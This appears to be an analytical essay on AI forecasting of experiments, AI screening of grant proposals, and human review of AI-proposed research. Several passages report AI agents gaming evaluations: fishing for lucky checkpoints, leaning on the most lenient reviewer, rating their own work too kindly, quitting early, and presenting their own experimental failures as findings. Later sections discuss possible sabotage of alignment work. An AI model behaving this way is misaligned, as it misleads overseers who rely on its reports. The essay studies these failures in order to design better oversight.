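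Twelve of the thirteen model setups also beat chance on the unpublished experiments, so the models weren't relying only on memory. But their skill varied widely with the question. Every setup had a correlation of at least 0.89 when ranking battery electrolytes by how well they conduct ions, while none did better than 0.07 when ranking the same kind of solutions by the range of voltages they can withstand. A funder would need to know which kind of question a proposal raises before trusting a model's answer.

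Older models were poor at judging which of their predictions were likely to be right. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 models and a group of human experts could predict experimental results in physics, chemistry and biology. The models got 14–26% right and the experts about 20%. But the experts got about 80% right on the questions they rated most predictable, and only about 5% on those they thought nobody could answer without doing the experiment. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated the question.

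A model's accuracy also depends on what it has to predict. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, found that GPT-5.4 could pick the method behind a scientific advance from four options 79% of the time. It was right only 49% of the time when asked whether a specific advance would happen by a given date. Many of the false claims in this second test were slightly altered versions of real results, which makes the test harder than judging whether a project is broadly feasible.

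Machine-learning experiments seem easier to predict. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose 288 changes to existing programs, ran each change, and asked five models to predict the new score. The results did not exist beforehand, so no model could have memorized them. The table expresses changes in units of the standard deviation of outcomes on each task, and its last column is calculated from the two before it.

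| Model | Right direction | Variance explained | Predicted change per unit of actual change | Actual change per unit of predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

Claude Opus 5.5's 0.49 is equivalent to a correlation of 0.70, far above anything in the grant literature. Two features of the experiment help explain this. Bansal and colleagues asked that half the changes make the score worse, so the pool contained more bad ideas than a funder would normally see. The tasks also came from old public competitions, and the models had probably read about what worked in them.

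All five models overestimated changes in the sense that matters to someone using the forecasts. When a model predicted a change of a given size, the actual change was smaller on average, as the last column shows. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate large changes, because the predicted change was smaller than the actual one. But that is expected of any sensible forecaster who is unsure, because their predictions will vary less than the results.

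AI systems can predict results much better when they have records of similar experiments. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, gave Claude Opus 5 the records of earlier experiments on the same AI system and asked it to predict the effect of new changes. Across five areas of AI research, the rank correlation between its predictions and the results rose from 0.51 to 0.77. In one of these areas, letting the model reason for as long as possible raised the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding the records raised it to 0.89. A funder's archive of old proposals and their results might therefore improve predictions more than a better model would.

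The success of a grant is much harder to predict than the results of these experiments, which each have one clear score. If success means citations over five years, a model whose training data ends in late 2026 also can't be tested fairly on new grants until after 2031. If it is tested on older grants, the resulting papers may already be in its training data.

The model will be obsolete by 2031. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how efficiently models design experiments by how much computing they need to match a human expert's result. It estimates that this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Funders may have to rely on earlier signs of success, such as whether a project's first experiment worked, or accept that any long-term test will describe an outdated model.

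### How funders use AI

Funders are interested in AI mainly because they have too many applications to review. At UK Research and Innovation, which oversees the British research councils, applications have risen by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants has halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*.

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, already uses AI to screen out weak proposals in its health research program. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024), in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*, describe how it works:

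1. The foundation trains three language models on the text and review scores of past proposals.
2. The models read each new proposal, and the system flags it only if all three put it in the lowest class.
3. Two experienced reviewers look at every flagged proposal. If either has a reasonable doubt, it goes to full peer review like the rest.

In a 2022 trial, the foundation ran this system alongside its normal process without acting on the results. The models flagged 116 of 546 proposals and the reviewers put 30 of them back, so the system would have removed 86, about a sixth of the total, before full review. One of those 86 won funding in the normal process. Roughly 5–7% of proposals win funding, so a random 86 would have included about five winners. The screening therefore did better than chance.

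The foundation put the system into use in 2023. The models flagged 98 of 493 proposals, and the reviewers agreed to remove 63 of them. Nobody knows how many of the 63 would have won, because they never had a full review. The foundation expects to treat discarded proposals as examples of weak ones when it retrains the models, so a mistake in one year could make the same mistake more likely in the next. It could detect such mistakes by sending a few randomly chosen flagged proposals to full review.

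Other funders have restricted reviewers' use of AI. By 2024 the NIH and the Australian Research Council had prohibited reviewers from using generative AI to analyze proposals or write reviews, because of concerns about accuracy, confidentiality and bias. The NSF told its reviewers in December 2023 not to upload proposals to AI tools it had not approved. These rules are hard to enforce, and Sandström and Thelwall note that reviewers often use AI even when told not to.

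A funder that uses AI itself can at least tell applicants that it does. Stanford Impact Labs tested AI to draw up a first shortlist, let applicants opt out, and kept people in the review, according to Stanford's *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*.

### How AI reviewers go wrong

AI models tend to give generous scores that are bunched together. In the British data, human reviewers gave average scores between 4.1 and 4.4 out of 6 in the four competitions, with a standard deviation of about 0.8. Gemma's averages were between 4.6 and 4.9, with a standard deviation of about 0.3, partly because each score was itself an average of ten scores. This does not affect a ranking based only on the model's scores, but it matters if a funder combines them with human scores. In the competition with the largest gap, replacing one of three reviewers with Gemma would raise a typical proposal's average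 by about a quarter of a point. A funder that did this for only some proposals would give those proposals an unfair advantage unless it first rescaled the scores.

Models' ratings can also depend on features that have little to do with the science. When "la Caixa" tested how each section of a proposal affected its rating, it found a proposal that would have scored better without its ethics section. *PaperScorer* (2026) presents models that predict whether a conference accepted a paper. They still worked when the researchers compressed the whole paper into a single image, so they may rely partly on the paper's appearance.

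Training and testing can reduce this problem. Wen and colleagues added the names of ten famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing ideas, and the names did not mislead their system. The system slightly favored longer ideas, but complicated mathematics misled it less than it did the human experts.

A model that learns from past winners may also reject good proposals because they are unusual. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues report that "la Caixa" warned its reviewers about this and made them responsible for rescuing such proposals. In the trial, the reviewers failed to rescue the one flagged project that went on to win. That project was largely different from what the program normally funds. Some reviewers worried that knowing a proposal had been flagged would prejudice them against it.

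The evidence on whether AI reviewers prefer AI-written work is mixed. Bansal and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models rated their own output higher than other text, although controlling for quality removed part of this preference. In their own experiment, models were no more optimistic about their own ideas than other models were, with an average difference of 0.01 standard deviations and a margin of error of about 0.07. Asking a model to predict a specific number that an experiment will check may leave less room for favoritism than asking how good an idea is, so this result may not apply when a funder asks for a general quality score.

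Adding more AI reviewers would not fix errors that the models share. In the laboratory tests, the rankings from different model setups correlated at 0.52 with each other but at 0.33 with the real results. With those correlations, averaging any number of similar models would raise the correlation with the results to at most 0.33 / √0.52, or about 0.46.

People may add more because they make different mistakes from the models. In the neuroscience test, questions that were hard for one model were mostly hard for the others too, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation between models and neuroscientists was only 0.15.

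## How should people review research agendas proposed by AI?

People at AI companies already have to approve research that an AI system planned. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Claude did none of the work fully autonomously.

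To make the estimate, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had taken it over. The estimate therefore relies on an AI system's rating of its own contribution. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, notes that leading can include deciding the direction of AI research. But the 26% covers many kinds of work, so it doesn't show how often Claude chose the direction.

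The AI laboratory Google DeepMind also credits AI with some of its recent progress. Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities in an interview published on November 29, 2026, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His statement is a general description, not a measurement like Anthropic's.

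Outsiders can check little of this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI's help (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

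AI systems seem to be better at planning a study than at deciding which study is worth doing. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work in November 2026, and none met the standard it expects of employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and preferred their own output to better human work. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

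This may change quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test set at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score against the human researcher's choice of next step rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. For now, people should probably spend more of their reviewing time on whether a question matters than on the details of the design.

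### What changes from grant review

AI systems can write proposals much faster than people can read them. If an AI system proposed 1,000 projects a week and each got three reviews that took one working day apiece, a company would need 600 full-time reviewers. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question facing science funders. Anthropic already limits human review when it monitors its AI agents. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer examination, and people look at about 50 of them.

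Many of the proposals would also come from the same model. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate ideas that language models derived from the scientists' own papers. Models that don't reason at length before answering kept producing similar ideas. Reasoning models produced more varied ideas, but no model suggested unprompted that an effect might be absent, which people do more freely. If 1,000 AI proposals vary half as much in quality as proposals from 1,000 different scientists, choosing the best one brings at most half the benefit.

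If the same model proposes and reviews a research agenda, it may miss its own mistakes. The preference for its own work that Epoch AI found would make this worse.

Human applicants also write to persuade, but they get only a few chances a year to learn what a panel likes. An AI system could test thousands of drafts on a copy of an AI judge in a day. Even without such practice, a proposer may pick the judge that suits it. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which two AI agents ran their own research projects. According to R&D World, the agents gave the most weight to their most lenient automated review tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports.

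Many machine-learning proposals take only hours or days to test, which is the big advantage over grant review. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had 18 models try to improve how an AI model is trained, in runs of up to eight days. The company valued the fast feedback but was not strongly convinced that the resulting methods would work at larger scale or be useful in real training.

### The best-scored of a thousand

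Choosing the top proposal from a very large pool makes it look much better than it is. Suppose a reviewer scores 1,000 proposals, and we put the scores on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest will be about 3.24. If scores correlate at 0.3 with quality, the selection-gain formula used earlier for lotteries gives the winner's expected quality:

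0.3 × 3.24 ≈ 0.97

The winner looks 3.2 standard deviations better than average, but we should expect it to be only about 1.0 better, and there is roughly a one in six chance that it is worse than average. Choosing it is still sensible, because a proposal picked at random would be only average in expectation. But it would be a mistake to fund it as if it were 3.2 standard deviations above average.

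A correlation of 0.3 may be generous, since reviewers' early and later scores were only weakly related in the experiment by Si and colleagues.

Generating more proposals helps little. The best-reviewed of a million proposals would score 4.9 standard deviations above average, but its actual quality would be only about 1.5 above. A funder could get the same result from the original 1,000 proposals by raising the correlation between scores and quality from 0.3 to 0.45.

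If the proposals are optimized to please the judge, the winner's expected quality falls. At a correlation of 0.3, quality accounts for 0.09 of the variance in scores and everything else for 0.91. Suppose some proposers learn tricks that impress the judge without improving the research, and this doubles the spread of the part unrelated to quality. Its variance then quadruples, and the correlation falls to:

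0.3 / √(0.09 + 4 × 0.91) ≈ 0.16

The winner's expected quality drops from about 1.0 to 0.5. If the tricks also make the research worse, the winner could be below average. If the tricks helped every proposal equally, the ranking would not change, but a fixed approval threshold would stop working.

These figures assume bell curves. If a judge occasionally makes enormous errors, perhaps because an unusual passage confuses it, the highest of 1,000 scores will probably result from one of those errors, and the winner may be no better than average.

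AI agents have already exploited the same effect in experimental results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which two models each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips to invent a training technique. When they struggled, both reran nearly identical experiments so that chance would make a useless method look better. One wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). If a useless method is run 20 times, its best result will be about 1.9 standard deviations above its average. After excluding gains from chance and adjusting for training time, Owen and Bye found that the better model achieved only 15% of the improvement in a human-written paper that neither model had seen.

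### Ways to choose better

The table compares several ways of choosing one project. Each judge's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with quality, and the short trials' results have a correlation of 0.5. The figures are calculated from bell curves, and nobody has tested them on AI proposals.

| How the funder chooses | Expected quality |
|---|---|
| Random draw | 0 |
| Best-scored of 1,000, one judge | 0.97 |
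| Best-scored of 1,000, three judges whose scores correlate at 0.7 | 1.09 |
| Best-scored of 1,000, three judges whose scores correlate at 0.25 | 1.37 |
| Best-scored of 1,000,000, one judge | 1.46 |
| One judge picks the best ten of 1,000, and short trials pick one of those | 1.54 |

Short trials do best here, though they are far from perfect. If each trial costs 5% as much as a full project, the ten trials cost half as much as one project. That is probably cheaper than having people review another 999,000 proposals.

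The grant evidence suggests using reviewers mainly to screen out flawed plans, because they are poor at ranking sound ones. With a very large pool, however, a loose screen sacrifices too much quality. Ten proposals drawn at random from the better-scored half of 1,000 would have an average quality of 0.24, compared with 0.80 for the ten with the best scores. Drawing ten at random from the best-scored 50 would give 0.62, which seems a reasonable compromise if the funder suspects that the highest scores come from proposals that fooled the judge.

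Screening works best when reviewers look for specific flaws, such as a dataset that doesn't exist, an unfair comparison, or a study where no possible result would change what the researchers do next.

AI systems can do some of this checking. In a twelve-week experiment, 936 AI agents run by 35 laboratories wrote studies and reviewed each other's work. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) concludes that the agents checked work reliably when they ran the code but had few new ideas. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) also reports that they still needed human guidance. The agents reviewed finished studies, and a proposal has no results to rerun, so we should expect less from AI reviewers of proposals.

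### Judges that make different mistakes

Averaging independent scores should help with AI judges as it does with grant reviewers, but three runs of the same model are not independent enough. In the table, three judges whose scores correlate at 0.7 add only 0.12 to what one judge achieves, while three whose scores correlate at 0.25 add 0.40. A funder could lower the correlation by combining models from different companies with human reviewers, and by hiding all scores until every judge has finished.

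Human reviewers share biases too. Evans found that scientists favored ideas resembling their own and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than about whether it was new. If all the reviewers come from one research group, adding more of them will not correct these biases.

Evans also trained a model on the scientists' ratings. It predicted the ratings up to 27% better than the strongest general-purpose models and came close to the consistency of human reviewers. Such a model could extend people's judgment to far more proposals. But it predicts how much scientists like an idea rather than whether the idea will succeed, and proposers could tailor their proposals to score well with it, as they could with other reviewers. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) warns that the automated reviewer it tested "cannot be trusted in isolation".

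One safeguard is a reserve judge whose scores the proposing system never sees. If the usual judge's scores rise month after month while the reserve judge's stay flat, the system is probably learning what the usual judge scores highly. This is a standard way to detect that a model has adapted too closely to a test, but no published study appears to have tried it on research agendas.

### Small budgets and stopping rules

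Program managers at ARPA-E set milestones and can end a failing project early. A funder could do the same with AI agents within days. The tests so far suggest that funders should not let the agents decide when to stop or change course. AI as Normal Technology describes a test in which two agents dropped their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. When a review criticized the work, they added caveats and carried on.

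The agents also reviewed their own work too leniently. R&D World reports that over ten rounds of revision, one agent mostly rated its own paper a "weak reject", while human experts rejected it outright. Each agent spent less than half of its $3,000 budget, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. A stopping rule therefore has to catch agents that stop too early as well as those that continue too long.

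Funders should set the rule for continued funding before the trial begins. For example, a funder might give an agent 2% of the full budget, name the result that would justify the next 10%, and have someone else repeat the successful experiment from scratch. The agent would have to report every run, because its best result means little if nobody knows how many times it tried.

Somebody also has to check that the trial tested the idea. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra gave those models too little room to answer, so 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A funder relying on that report might have stopped a good project or expanded a bad one.

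Short trials favor ideas that produce results quickly. Grant panels already tend to turn down risky renewals, and a rule that every idea must show progress within a week could be even harsher. A funder could set aside part of its budget for longer projects, much as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds people for longer periods, but it would have to choose those projects with less evidence.

### Measuring the reviewers

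The NIH has collected scores for decades without learning how accurately its reviewers judged the proposals they rejected. An AI company that runs short trials could learn this about its own reviewers much sooner.

Before each trial, every reviewer would write down the chance that the project will reach a stated result. Afterwards, the company would square the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) and average the squares over many trials. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the project succeeds and 0.64 if it fails, so lower is better. If one trial in five succeeds, someone who always says 20% will average 0.16 without reading any proposals, so a reviewer has to average below 0.16 to add anything.

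The company would also have to try some of the proposals that reviewers reject. If it tried about 85 proposals drawn at random from the whole range of scores, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between scores and trial results. At five a week, this would take four months. Detecting a correlation of 0.1 would require almost 800 proposals. The draw should exclude anything unsafe. A good trial result is only a sign of long-term value.

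This design comes from the problems with grant data. No AI company appears to have published such a test of its reviewers, but outsiders could run one or check a company's results. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would need to see both rejected and approved proposals and be free to publish their findings. METR's experience with redactions suggests that this freedom should be agreed in advance.

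### Safety research that nobody can test soon

None of these methods works well when success can't be observed in time. Suppose an AI system proposes a way to make its successors honest even when nobody can check their answers. Researchers can test a model on questions whose answers they know, but a model that is honest only when someone can check would also pass. Nobody could score reviewers' forecasts of whether the successors would be honest when unchecked, and trying rejected plans at random would not show which were good.

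There are still strong reasons to keep people in charge of such research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that AI systems could sabotage alignment experiments or tamper with the training of future systems. An AI system is also a poor judge of whether another system with the same training has safe goals. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that uncertainty about alignment means developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. People are also slow, which leaves more time to notice mistakes.

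One argument against relying on human reviewers is that their judgment is weak even where researchers have checked it. Grant panels predict results poorly, and the reviewers in the experiment by Si and colleagues overrated AI ideas as a group. Another is that human review delays useful safety work. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder. Delaying safety research while other AI development continues could be dangerous.

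Reviewers' approval may be weak evidence that an AI-written plan will work. Suppose one in ten AI-written safety plans would work, and reviewers approve 80% of the good plans and 30% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 plans, they approve 80 good ones and 270 bad ones, so an approved plan has only a 23% chance of working. If a second group with the same approval rates but independent errors also has to approve, the chance rises to 44%. The second approval adds almost nothing if both groups fall for the same arguments.

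Reviewers could practice on plans in which other people have planted flaws, or on older safety questions whose answers are now known. This would give at least rough estimates of the 80% and the 30%. But a capable AI system may make or hide mistakes in ways that nobody thought to imitate, so the estimates would probably be too optimistic.

Approving a safety plan and relying on its conclusions should therefore be separate decisions. If reviewers approve a poor plan, and the work itself is safe to carry out, the company loses some computing time. Weak human judgment is good enough for approving such work, as it is for small grants, and reviewers can approve plans they find odd. But if the company releases a powerful system based on the research, it may be unable to undo a mistake. Nothing in the grant evidence suggests that expert opinion alone is reliable enough for that decision.
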